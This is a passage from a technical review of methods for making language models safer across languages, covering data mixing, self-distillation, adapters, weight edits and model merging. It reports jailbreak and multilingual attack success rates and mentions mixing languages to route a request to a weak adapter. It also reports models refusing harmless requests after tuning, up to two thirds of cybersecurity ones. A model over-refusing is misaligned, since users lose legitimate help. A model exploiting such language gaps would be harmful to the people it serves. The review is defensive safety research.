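Small tests leave wide margins. If a model gives two harmful answers to 100 requests, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. To tell two rates *p₁* and *p₂* apart, a test needs roughly this many prompts for each model:

prompts = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The constant 7.84 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 prompts per model, so the 1,400 requests per language that Krasnodębska and colleagues used are enough. MultiJail's 315 prompts are enough to tell 5% from 11%, but not from 8%. Comparing two models prompt by prompt on the same requests can lower the number needed.

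Translating the same requests into more languages adds less information than it seems to, because a request that is easy to refuse in Czech is probably easy to refuse in Slovak too. Neuwinger and colleagues allow for this by treating each original request and all its versions as one unit. Their method still gives too narrow a range when a model never answers harmfully. It puts Olmo 3.1's rate of harmful answers in English between 0.0% and 0.0%, although the true rate could be almost 2% even with no harmful answers to 200 requests.

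Such doubts apply to these smaller effects but not to the largest ones in this field, which include the fall from 54% to 6% in Latvian after English-only tuning and the rise from 32% to 95% in Swahili in Llama 2.

| Reported difference | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 on MultiJail: 2.3% with the method of Miao and colleagues, 3.3% with the best rival | About 36 harmful answers against 52, all from translations of the same 315 requests |
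| Qwen2.5 in Swahili, in the tests by Yang and colleagues: 56% before tuning, 51% after | About five answers |
| Llama 3.1 on HarmBench, in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues: 1.7% after fine-tuning, 2.0% after preference tuning | The direction depends on the judge |
| Safe answers in Al Sahili's project: 0.805 with English reasoning, 0.826 with translated reasoning | Two points in one small model |
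| The 8B model of Krasnodębska and colleagues: 2.5% with English data only, 2.1% with every language except English | One training run for each mix |

The last of these comparisons already uses 16,800 requests, so adding more would not settle it. The 70B model's erratic results in Polish suggest that single runs can differ considerably. Until researchers repeat such runs with different random seeds, nobody can say how much of a gap between two mixes comes from their languages.

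## Choosing the languages and proportions of the safety data

A team can act on these findings by mixing data, which means training one model on safety data from several languages in chosen proportions, usually alongside general instructions. This doesn't require changing the model's design or merging separately trained models. If some languages have far fewer examples than others, the team must first decide how often to repeat the examples in those languages.

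### Repeating a small set of examples

Suppose the team has 10,000 safety examples in English, 1,000 in Italian and 100 in Swahili. Training draws 11,100 examples, the same number as in one pass through the data. The sampling formula from machine translation gives the following shares.

| Sampling temperature | English | Italian | Swahili | Times the model sees each Swahili example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
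| 1 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% | 8 |
| 5 | 49.3% | 31.1% | 19.6% | 22 |

The last row uses each count raised to the power of 1/5, which gives 6.31, 3.98 and 2.51. The Swahili figure is 19.6% of their total, so Swahili gets about 2,180 draws from only 100 examples. English gets about 5,470 draws, so at least 4,500 of its examples go unused. If the team trained three times as long, the model would see each Swahili example 65 times.

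A model that sees the same 100 examples so often may memorise them. It could then refuse those exact requests but answer them when they are reworded. If most of the examples are refusals, it could also learn to refuse anything in Swahili. Training loss would be low in both cases, so the team should test the model on harmful and harmless Swahili requests kept out of training.

The translation experiments provide little evidence that a temperature of 5 would work well here. Google's smallest language had about 35,000 sentence pairs, while the team has only 100 Swahili examples, and Shaham and colleagues often got better results with a temperature of 1 or 2. Adding distinct examples would help more than raising the temperature. If the team translated 900 of its English examples into Swahili, a temperature of 5 would give Swahili 28% of the draws, but the model would see each example only about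 three times.

### Safety data in 44 languages

The largest training experiments here used a much more even mix. Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp from matched harmful and harmless requests, with about 2,500 main templates in each of 44 languages. The fine-tuning mix was 10.5% harmful requests with refusals, 16.0% harmless requests with answers, and 73.5% general instructions.

The harmless part includes 25,103 short requests that begin with words such as "Write" or "Explain". Without them, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests because they were short.

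The researchers fine-tuned each model on this mix, then used preference tuning. The table shows results for three finished models on held-out requests from WildGuardMix and on HarmBench requests wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into answering). Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after preference tuning.

| Model | Harmful answers, WildGuardMix | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests in jailbreak wording |
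|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8B) | 10.5% → 2.3% → 0.5% | 31.8% → 0.9% → 0.2% | 5.3% → 20.5% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10.5% → 0.7% → 0.8% | 24.6% → 0.9% → 0.5% | 8.2% → 11.0% → 10.3% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 15.1% → 1.5% → 0.8% | 22.3% → 1.5% → 1.0% | 10.0% → 35.9% → 21.3% |

All three models resisted attacks far better after training, but they also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The training data also contained jailbreaks, so the test shows only that the models resist a familiar kind of attack.

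English also became safer. The attack success rate on ordinary HarmBench requests in English fell from 5.5% to 0.9% for Apertus, from 9.9% to 0.2% for Llama and from 1.3% to 0.3% for Olmo. The translation research suggested that English would stay safe if English examples remained a substantial part of the mix. But this safety data had nearly equal numbers of examples in 44 languages, so English probably made up only a few percent of it, and a small share can be enough to keep English safe.

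The tests also covered 16 languages that were not in the safety data. These are the average ASRs on translated HarmBench requests before training and after both stages.

| Model | 43 trained languages other than English | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8B) | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

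Safety data in a language therefore added little, on average, once the model had such data in 44 others. But several of the held-out languages, such as Catalan, Galician and Bosnian, have close relatives in the training data. In Apertus, the ASR fell from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili, which had training data, but only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, which did not.

Including a language in the safety data did not always make a model safer in that language either. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training on data that included Amharic, while the same training cut Apertus's from 31.8% to 1.3%. Olmo's rate may have been low before training because the model wrote Amharic too poorly to give many harmful answers, a problem Qwen had with Swahili in an earlier experiment.

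Neuwinger and colleagues used the same mix in every full run, so these results cannot show whether 10 languages would have worked as well as 44, or whether a different share of Amharic would have helped Olmo.

### How much general data to add

They did vary the general instructions. The table compares fine-tuning on the safety data alone with fine-tuning on the full mix. Both models had gone through only their original training before this fine-tuning.

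| Measure | Apertus, safety data only | Apertus, full mix | Apertus 1.5, safety data only | Apertus 1.5, full mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench outside English | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Refusals of matching harmless requests | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| Refusals of harmless cybersecurity requests in English | 38.7% | 4.6% | 66.6% | 5.2% |
| Score for following instructions | 46.8 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 73.2 |
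| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.6 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 57.7 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 3.2 | 14.4 | 3.7 | 9.6 |

General data hardly changed the ASR, so it did not dilute the safety training. It helped most clearly in cybersecurity, where models trained on safety data alone refused up to two thirds of the harmless requests. This problem did not appear on the matched requests, probably because they resemble the training data. Preference tuning later cut the cybersecurity refusals to about 4% or less even without general data, but it did not fix the weaker instruction following.

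The general data also had drawbacks. Both models were more toxic with it, and Apertus 1.5 lost general knowledge as well as the arithmetic described earlier. The general data therefore needs to be checked as carefully as the refusals. A finished model already follows instructions, so it might need less general data than these two did, but the published results include no test of this.

### One language or several

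One study reached the opposite conclusion about mixing. Beniwal and colleagues, who studied toxic text rather than refusals, concluded that training on one language worked better than training on nine. They tuned four models in three ways:

- Cross-lingual tuning used 300 neutral sentences in one language.
- Multilingual tuning used all 2,700 sentences from the nine languages.
- Proportional tuning used 10%, 20% or 30% of the sentences in each language. It varied the amount of data, not the balance between languages.

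With the untuned models included and each test language counted separately, this makes 126 configurations per model, or 504 in total.

The effect of training on a single language depends heavily on the language. Ukrainian and Chinese sentences made Aya Expanse (8B) more toxic, as English and Hindi sentences did in the results described earlier. Arabic, Amharic and Russian sentences cut the average toxicity score by less than two points out of 100, far less than Spanish and German sentences did. Data in the test language could even be the worst choice. Chinese sentences raised toxicity in Chinese by 15 points, more than any other training language did, while German sentences lowered it by 11.

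These figures suggest a simpler reason for the poor results of mixing. Four of the nine languages made Aya Expanse more toxic when used alone, and they supplied four ninths of the multilingual data, so the mix could do worse than Spanish alone even if the languages did not interfere with each other. The multilingual runs also used nine times as many sentences, and this extra training gave the models more chance of forgetting what they had already learned. Beniwal and colleagues report that multilingual and proportional tuning made the models worse at predicting text.

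To separate these causes, the researchers would have to compare 300 Spanish sentences with 300 sentences split between Spanish and German, two languages that each helped on their own. Before mixing its own data, a team can run a check that takes less compute, by training a small copy of its model on each language separately and looking for any language whose examples do harm by themselves.

### Using the model's own English caution

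The team may not need to buy written answers in Swahili. Qin and colleagues developed multilingual self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour in English. The method needs harmful requests in several languages but no example answers.

1. Make two copies of the model, called the teacher and the student.
2. Give the student a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
3. Give the teacher the same request in Bengali and English, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
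4. Have one of the copies write an answer. In the "on-policy" version this is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
5. At each token of that answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and leave the teacher unchanged.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is an average over the tokens of the answer:

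loss = average of [*w* × sum over possible next tokens of *p_S* × log(*p_S* ÷ *p_T*)]

Here *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two copies agree completely. The weight *w* directs training towards the tokens that matter most:

*w* ∝ (1 − teacher's uncertainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's first choice)

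The teacher's uncertainty ranges from 0, when it assigns all the probability to one next token, to 1, when its 32 most likely tokens are equally probable. The weights are scaled to average 1 over each answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The teacher gives the refusal token a probability of 90% and the student gives it 20%. The divergence is then 1.36 and the weight, before scaling, is 0.72. When the student's probability reaches 85%, the divergence falls to 0.01 and the weight to 0.14, so training has little left to correct.

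The researchers trained four models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail for the on-policy version and for ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4o. Both harmful and invalid answers count as failures. The six held-out languages are Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

| Model | Held-out average, before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Swahili, before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
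|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 21.2% | 35.2% | 2.4% | 32.1% | 94.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 28.9% | 11.5% | 2.5% | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 24.4% | 22.1% | 7.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 27.0% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 67.6% |

Llama 2's safety in Thai and Swahili collapsed after fine-tuning on four other languages. Self-distillation used requests in the same four languages, but it made the model safer in Thai and Swahili. The collapse therefore came from the training method, not simply from leaving those two languages out.

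Qwen3 still failed on 68% of Swahili requests, mostly because it gave invalid answers (61% of requests). It could correctly identify a harmful request while reasoning in English, then reply with nonsense in Swahili. It therefore needs training on more Swahili text rather than on more examples of refusals.

Self-distillation also did much less damage to general ability than fine-tuning. Llama 3 scored 48.2 on a multilingual knowledge exam both before training and after self-distillation, but 17.7 after fine-tuning. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of self-distillation, because the fine-tuning data contained no general instructions, and including some might have limited the loss.

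The teacher's instructions and the English request both reduced failures. With both, Llama 3 failed on an average of 2.0% of MultiJail requests across all ten languages. It failed on 7.0% when the teacher got only the English request and 8.0% when the teacher got only the instructions. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal raised failures to 11.6% and lowered the knowledge score to 18.6. Removing the weighting had a smaller effect, raising average failures to 3.3%.

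One pass of self-distillation on Llama 3 took about twice as long as fine-tuning (2.1 hours against 1.05 on one chip). When both methods ran for 30 minutes, self-distillation still failed less often (2.7% against 12.3%). But it requires good translations of the requests and a model that is already safe in English.

### Making the languages look alike inside the model

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also avoid using answers in other languages, but they still need English ones. They used 2,835 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and had GPT-4o translate only the requests into nine languages. While the model learns from the English answers, a second loss trains it to represent all ten versions of a request in the same way.

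For each version, the researchers take the model's activations at the last token of the request, usually from the final layer. A small trainable component turns them into a shorter list of numbers, which the researchers scale to length 1. They put the ten lists side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₀, which measure how much the lists vary along separate directions. If all ten point the same way, σ₁ is about 3.16 and the others are zero. If all ten are at right angles, every value is 1. The consistency loss rewards a large first value:

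consistency loss = −log[e^(σ₁/τ) ÷ (e^(σ₁/τ) + e^(σ₂/τ) + … + e^(σ₁₀/τ))]

total loss = loss on the English answers + λ × consistency loss

The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between the singular values, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets. With two languages and τ at 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.69 when the cosine between their lists is 0 (right angles), 0.31 when it is 0.2, and 0.01 when it is 0.8.

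The next table shows ASRs on MultiJail. The English answers were used for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with and without the consistency loss.

| Model and test languages | Before | English DPO | English DPO and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), five languages in training | 17.3% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), five held-out languages | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), five languages in training | 4.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
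| Gemma 2 (9B), five held-out languages | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

In Qwen's held-out languages, the consistency loss cut harmful answers from about 57 to 8 out of 1,575. But those languages (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese) were already fairly safe. The hardest languages, such as Swahili and Kurdish, all had translated requests in training. On a second test of 180 requests, English DPO raised the share of safe answers in Swahili only from 6% to 7%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 93%.

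English DPO alone transferred better in smaller models. It raised the average share of safe answers across ten languages by 16 percentage points in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 points with 3 billion and 7 points with 7 billion. This may be partly because the larger models started out safer, but their Swahili scores left plenty of room for improvement. Using a larger model therefore does not reduce the need for translated requests.

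The effect on multilingual ability differed between models. Qwen's score on a multilingual exam fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. English scores barely changed. In low-resource languages, the models often replied in English, and Bu and colleagues suggest that the models block some requests because they can't reliably interpret them. Using a middle layer instead of the last one preserved more multilingual ability but improved safety less.

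The researchers also tested damaged translations by cutting short, garbling or adding irrelevant text to 30% of the translated sentences. The share of safe answers stayed at about 96%, while the multilingual exam score fell to 45.8. They conclude that safety training tolerates noisy translation. But if the method works even when a Kurdish request doesn't match its English version, the model may partly be learning to treat Kurdish itself as a warning sign. Nearly all the training requests were harmful, so little in the data would correct this. Testing the model on harmless Kurdish requests that sound dangerous would show whether this had happened.

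### When data in the target language earn their cost

A few training languages are often enough if the model already writes the target language well and the dangers are the same everywhere. This was true of Thai when Yang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1. In such cases, the team can keep its English examples, add one or two other languages that did well in small trials, and spend the rest of its budget on testing. Test requests are cheaper than training examples because nobody has to write answers to them.

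If harmful requests still succeed, translated requests are the next thing to buy. Self-distillation can use them without written answers, and both methods above worked with only a few thousand requests. Doing without written answers saves a modest amount if a model would otherwise write them. Qin and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's answers at $650 for fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference pairs. It saves more in languages that GPT-4o writes badly, where the team would have to pay native speakers to write or correct the answers.

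Complete examples in the target language are worth the money when tests find a problem that English data cannot fix. If the model refuses harmless Swahili requests, it needs more of those requests with good answers. If it refuses Swahili requests in English, it needs examples of refusals in Swahili. If it misses a local slur or a dangerous local product, it needs examples from people who know about them. The Hausa results for Apertus also support using local data, because many harmful Hausa requests still succeeded after training on 44 other languages.

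With money for 3,000 examples, the team could start with a few hundred Swahili test requests, half of them harmless, and try self-distillation on translated requests. If the model then answers in broken Swahili, the team should spend the remaining money on ordinary Swahili text. If it writes good Swahili but still gives harmful answers, the team would do better to buy 1,000 varied Swahili examples than to buy 100 and repeat them 22 times.

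## Shared adapters, language-specific parameters and merged models

A team must also decide which of the model's weights its safety data can change. Training on Italian examples can help or harm safety in Swahili if both languages share the same weights, but not if each language has its own. Most methods that researchers have tried fall between these extremes.

### One adapter or twelve

At rank 16, a LoRA adapter for a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. A team can train one such adapter on safety data from twelve languages and use it for every request. Alternatively, it can train a separate adapter for each language, for a total of 1,572,864 weights, or 9.4% of the original. Both options are small enough that storage seldom matters.

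The two designs differ in how the languages affect each other during training. Let *e* be the change to the weights that an English example calls for, and *s* the change that a Swahili example calls for. If one adapter learns from both, then for a small step:

fall in Swahili loss ≈ step size × (*e* · *s* + *s* · *s*)

This is a simplified version of an analysis by Miao and colleagues. The first product is positive when the two changes point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. The second is never negative, because it multiplies the change from Swahili data by itself. Suppose *e* is (1, 2) and *s* is (1, −1). The first product is then −1 and the second is 2, so training on English alone harms Swahili, but training on both languages helps it because the products sum to 1.

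Training a separate adapter for each language stops safety examples in one language from helping or harming safety in another. Each language gets only what its own examples teach, plus whatever the frozen model already knew. A team with 100 Swahili examples would probably get worse results in Swahili, because its English and Italian examples could no longer help. Languages without any safety data lose more. If none of a model's twelve adapters is for Hausa, none of them is used for a request in Hausa, whereas a shared adapter is active for every request.

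Separate adapters also require a system that detects the language of each request and loads the matching adapter. Detection is hard for very short requests and for languages that people often type in another script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. When a request mixes languages, no single adapter is the right one. If someone writes an English sentence with a Swahili word for the dangerous item, the system might load the English adapter, which was never trained on that word. An attacker could also mix languages on purpose so that the system loads the weakest adapter.

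One compromise is to train separate adapters for language and task. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 design by Pfeiffer and colleagues that stacks an adapter trained on ordinary text in a language with one trained on a task. For a new language, the developer swaps only the language adapter. The task adapter could in principle be a safety adapter, but the design still depends on detecting the language.

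A model can lose its earlier safety whether it is trained with one adapter or twelve. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, all the safety losses after harmless training came from LoRA adapters. A team can undo such damage by removing the adapter.

### Language adapters in translation

Translation researchers faced the same choice. In 2019, Ankur Bapna and Orhan Firat added small trainable layers to a finished translation model, with a separate set for each language pair. The shared model stayed fixed, and the added layers recovered much of the quality that languages with plenty of data had lost by sharing. Shaham and colleagues describe a 2021 design that learned which of the model's parameters to switch on for each language pair.

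Shaham and colleagues doubt that such methods are usually necessary, because a larger model and better-chosen proportions of training data for each language can reduce interference without them. Researchers had often demonstrated the methods on small models, where interference is worst. In Shaham and colleagues' tests, a shared model with 11 million parameters and a sampling temperature of 5 scored 14.5 BLEU from English into Czech, compared with 19.6 for a separate model of the same size. With 704 million parameters and a temperature of 1, the shared model beat the separate ones in all fifteen languages, from French (40.7 against 40.0) to Gujarati (10.3 against 1.3).

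Only half of this advice carries over easily to safety tuning. Adjusting the proportions takes little effort and is worth trying first. Using a larger model may not help, because the models that safety teams tune are already far larger than these, and some still lose safety. Sharing one adapter also hurt translation into English in the large models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

### Soteria and the heads that matter for a language

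*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) changes only about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen separately for each language. It works with attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 1,024 heads.

To find the heads that matter for Bengali, the researchers translate five simple tasks, such as naming opposites or capital cities. They show the model a few solved examples and record each head's average activation. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly, and replace one head's activation at a time with its earlier average. If this makes the right answer much more probable, that head matters for Bengali.

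The second step removes harm from those heads. The researchers train a copy of the model on harmful questions with harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the copy's. The difference, called the harm vector, shows how the weights move as a model becomes more harmful. They keep only the parts that belong to the output weights of the chosen heads and move the original model the opposite way:

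safer weights = original weights − λ × harm vector for the chosen heads

The constant λ sets the strength of the change. This method requires building a harmful model but not writing refusals.

The 3% figure comes from choosing half of the heads. Each head has 128 × 4,096 output weights, so the 512 chosen heads have 268 million of the model's 8 billion weights. If each language gets half of the heads, the sets for two languages are likely to overlap a good deal, which would mean the method isolates languages less than its description suggests.

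Banerjee and colleagues report that attack success rates on MultiJail fell by 40% to 60% in high-resource languages but only 15% to 30% in low-resource ones. The low-resource figures are doubtful because the paper's text puts many of the starting rates above 60%, while none in the published table is higher than 52%.

That table covers a second version, which uses one set of heads for all languages and so needs no language detection. The set contains the heads that rank highly in at least three quarters of the twelve languages. Across four models, the ASR on MultiJail fell in 47 of 48 model-language combinations and did not change in the other. Llama 3.1's average fell from 41.5% to 22.0%. Its English ASR started at 43%, far above what other studies measured for the same model, probably because the judge flagged anything that raised ethical concerns.

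The same version did worse on XThreatBench, a set of 250 requests per language that the researchers wrote. In Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, the ASR fell from 7% to 2% in English but rose in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu. The rise in Thai, from 5% to 16%, is too large to be chance. Choosing heads that matter in most languages therefore does not prevent interference.

General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on the MMLU exam went from 73 to 72.9, and the other three models also stayed within 0.1 points. The exam does not measure over-refusal.

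### A shared adapter with a mask

Xie and colleagues take the opposite approach and confine training to neurons that support safety in several languages at once. Their method trains an ordinary LoRA adapter but blocks most of its effect:

new output = original output + mask × adapter output

The mask is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for all others. The researchers compared four choices, using the same multilingual safety data. A standard adapter had no mask. The "shared" mask included only the safety neurons found in all six of their languages. The "English" mask included the same number of neurons as the shared mask, but chosen from English alone. The "union" mask included every neuron that ranked highly in at least one of the six languages. MGSM is a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages.

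| Adapter | Neurons it can change | Qwen3 (8B): ASR | MMLU | MGSM | Llama 3.1 (8B): ASR | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.4% | 72.6 | 56.0 | 26.5% | 67.8 | 47.0 |
| Standard | All | 5.5% | 71.3 | 44.4 | 4.7% | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| English | 0.12–0.15% | 8.3% | 72.3 | 45.0 | 6.8% | 67.1 | 43.9 |
| Union | 0.92–1.35% | 6.4% | 72.3 | 58.5 | 4.9% | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| Shared | 0.12–0.15% | 7.5% | 72.4 | 58.0 | 5.3% | 67.0 | 46.1 |

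The standard adapter made both models safest but lowered their arithmetic scores by 9 to 12 points. The shared and union masks preserved nearly all of the arithmetic performance and scored at most two points lower on safety than the standard adapter. A mask looks like a good tradeoff for a team whose model gets worse at other tasks after safety tuning.

Xie and colleagues conclude that neurons shared across languages are better to train than an equal number chosen from English. That holds in both models, and the gap is largest in Qwen's arithmetic scores. But the union did at least as well as the shared set on almost every measure, so a neuron does not have to matter in every language to be worth training. The two sets' ASRs differ by about 22 answers out of 1,890 in Qwen and 8 in Llama, too few to rank them after one run each.

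The choice of neurons may also matter less than limiting the change. In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses English as the reference point for finding shared neurons, brought Llama's ASR over four languages to 4.4%, the same as the new method. In Gemma 2 (9B), the new method did better, at 1.4% against 2.8%.

The masked adapter also made models safer in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, none of which was used to choose the neurons. Average ASR across these languages fell from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen. This supports transfer across languages, but the comparison doesn't include a standard adapter, which might have transferred just as well.

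The masks protect arithmetic ability from safety tuning, but none of them separates one language from another. Italian and Swahili examples still train the same adapter and can still conflict.

### Calculating an edit instead of training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* describes a way to change a model's weights without training. The method assumes that the model responds properly to harmful requests in English and adjusts the weights so that it responds the same way in other languages.

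The researchers first find the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. They record what those neurons receive when the model reads a harmful request in, say, Bengali, and how the same neurons respond in English. The gap between the English response and the Bengali one is what the edit has to close. They then solve for the edit that makes this sum as small as possible:

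(remaining gap on harmful requests)² + γ × (change on harmless requests)² + λ × (size of the edit)²

The constants γ and λ set the weight given to the last two terms. In an invented example with one weight, a harmful Bengali request sends the neuron an input of 2. The weight is 1.5, so the neuron's response is 3, which is 2 below the English response of 5. Raising the weight by 1 would close the gap, but it would also raise the response to harmless requests, which send an input of 1, by 1. With γ at 1 and λ at 0, the best edit raises the weight by 0.8, which brings the harmful response to 4.6 and raises the harmless one by 0.8. A real edit involves thousands of weights, and a formula gives the best answer in one pass.

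The researchers also limited the edit's rank. In Llama 3.2 (1B), rank 4 worked about as well as rank 512. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that rank-1 adapters are enough to teach refusal in English.

The next table shows the number of unsafe answers to 313 requests. The researchers compared their edit with MPO, a form of multilingual preference tuning, and with the two methods combined.

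| Model and language | Before | Edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), Bengali | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 | 109 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

The edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali in every model, but many remained, and Hebrew answers became slightly less safe in both Llama models. In the Llama models, the edit reduced unsafe answers more than MPO did on average, but MPO did better in the Qwen models. Using both usually gave the best result, so the edit may be most useful as an addition to training.

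Arithmetic and exam scores mostly changed little, but that depended on the harmless requests used in the calculation. When the researchers left out one of their two sets of these requests, the small Llama's arithmetic score fell from 18.4 to 11.0, and when they left out the other, it fell to 0.1. The method involves no training, but it still needs well-chosen requests in each language.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tests an even simpler edit, a rank-1 change that pushes a model's activations along a refusal direction. The researchers calculated the direction from either English or Arabic requests and tested each version in both languages. Transfer was weaker in Yi-6B-Chat, especially for Arabic, where the model refused few harmful requests before the edit.

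### Swapping layers between two models

Developers often improve a model's Korean or Swahili by training it on ordinary instructions in that language, but this can make the model less safe. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, try to restore safety by combining two fine-tuned copies of the same model, one trained on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language and the other on about 2,000 English safety examples.

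The method measures how much each layer changed from the original in the safety copy and in the language copy, as a share of each copy's total change. It takes each layer from the copy where that share is clearly larger, or averages the two versions if the shares are nearly equal. A finer version makes this choice separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

The table gives the average share of unsafe answers on MultiJail in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Each cell shows the results from two automatic judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard.

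| Model | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% / 32.6% | 41.4% / 22.2% |
| Language copy | 53.9% / 37.8% | 51.9% / 32.3% |
| English safety copy | 24.2% / 16.0% | 41.3% / 21.6% |
| One model trained on both datasets | 38.7% / 26.0% | 42.7% / 25.8% |
| Layers swapped | 31.4% / 18.7% | 38.1% / 21.5% |

Swapping removed the harm that language training had done and, in Llama, made the model much safer than the original. It also worked better than training on both datasets together. However, that comparison favours swapping, because safety examples made up only about 3% of the mixed data, while the safety copy influenced every layer of the swapped model. A mix with more safety data might have worked as well.

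For Llama, the English safety copy was safer than any of the combined models. Layer swapping is meant to keep what the language copy learned, but here that copy had learned little. It scored lower than the original model on a knowledge exam and in arithmetic. The swapped model scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the English safety copy on the three ability tests but gave more unsafe answers.

Both the method and the test had limits in Swahili. In Qwen, both judges rated the Swahili answers slightly less safe after swapping than in the original model. In Llama, one judge rated 55.9% of the original model's Swahili answers unsafe, while the other rated only 14.7% unsafe. The judges matched human labels on 64% and 70% of a sample of 50 Swahili answers.

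### Merging models trained on one language each

Merging extends this idea to any number of models. A team trains a separate copy of the original model on each language, then combines the copies' weights into one model. Unlike separate adapters, a merged model needs no language detection, and it takes no more compute to run than the original.

The simplest merge is a weighted average:

merged weights = α₁ × weights of model 1 + α₂ × weights of model 2 + …

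The α values add up to 1. Averaging can cancel useful changes, so researchers often use a method called TIES. It discards the smallest changes, picks the sign with the greater total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose Italian training raised a weight by 0.4, French training raised it by 0.2, and Swahili training lowered it by 0.3. A plain average raises the weight by 0.1. TIES discards the Swahili change and raises the weight by 0.3, the average of the other two. Merging can therefore bring back interference that training the languages together would have caused.

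Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested merging models for safety in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They began with Aya 23 (8B), which its developers had not optimised for safety. They trained one copy per language on a mix of safety and general data, merged the six copies with TIES, and compared the result with one model trained on all six languages. Merging cut harmful output by up to 6.6% more than training on all six languages did and raised general performance by up to 3.8%.

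Merging improves safety modestly. The multilingual mix had already cut harmful answers by 56.6% compared with the starting model. If the 6.6% is a difference in percentage points, as the paper's other comparisons are, merging cut harmful answers by about 63%.

Merging only the English, French and Spanish copies improved safety by about 2% and general performance by about 6% compared with merging all six. Aakanksha and colleagues see this as evidence of interference between languages. But they chose those three languages for their similarity, so the gains could come from merging fewer languages or from merging more similar ones.

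They also merged a safety model with a general model, both trained on all six languages, and the results depended heavily on the merging method. After preference tuning, TIES cut harmful answers by 10.4 points more than the mix but lowered the general win rate by 7.4 points. Another method, which blends two models along a curve instead of a straight line, improved safety by 3.1 points and the win rate by 7.0 points. English gained least, and with plain averaging its safety improved by about 25 points less than with the mix.

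### Have later studies confirmed the advantage of merging?

No later study repeats this comparison of single-language safety models with a multilingual mix. Shin and Hwang come closest, although their models differ in task as well as language. In Llama, a TIES merge gave fewer unsafe answers than the mix under both judges (35.5% against 38.7% with Gemma 3 as judge), but in Qwen it gave more (45.2% against 42.7%).

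Studies of general ability also disagree:

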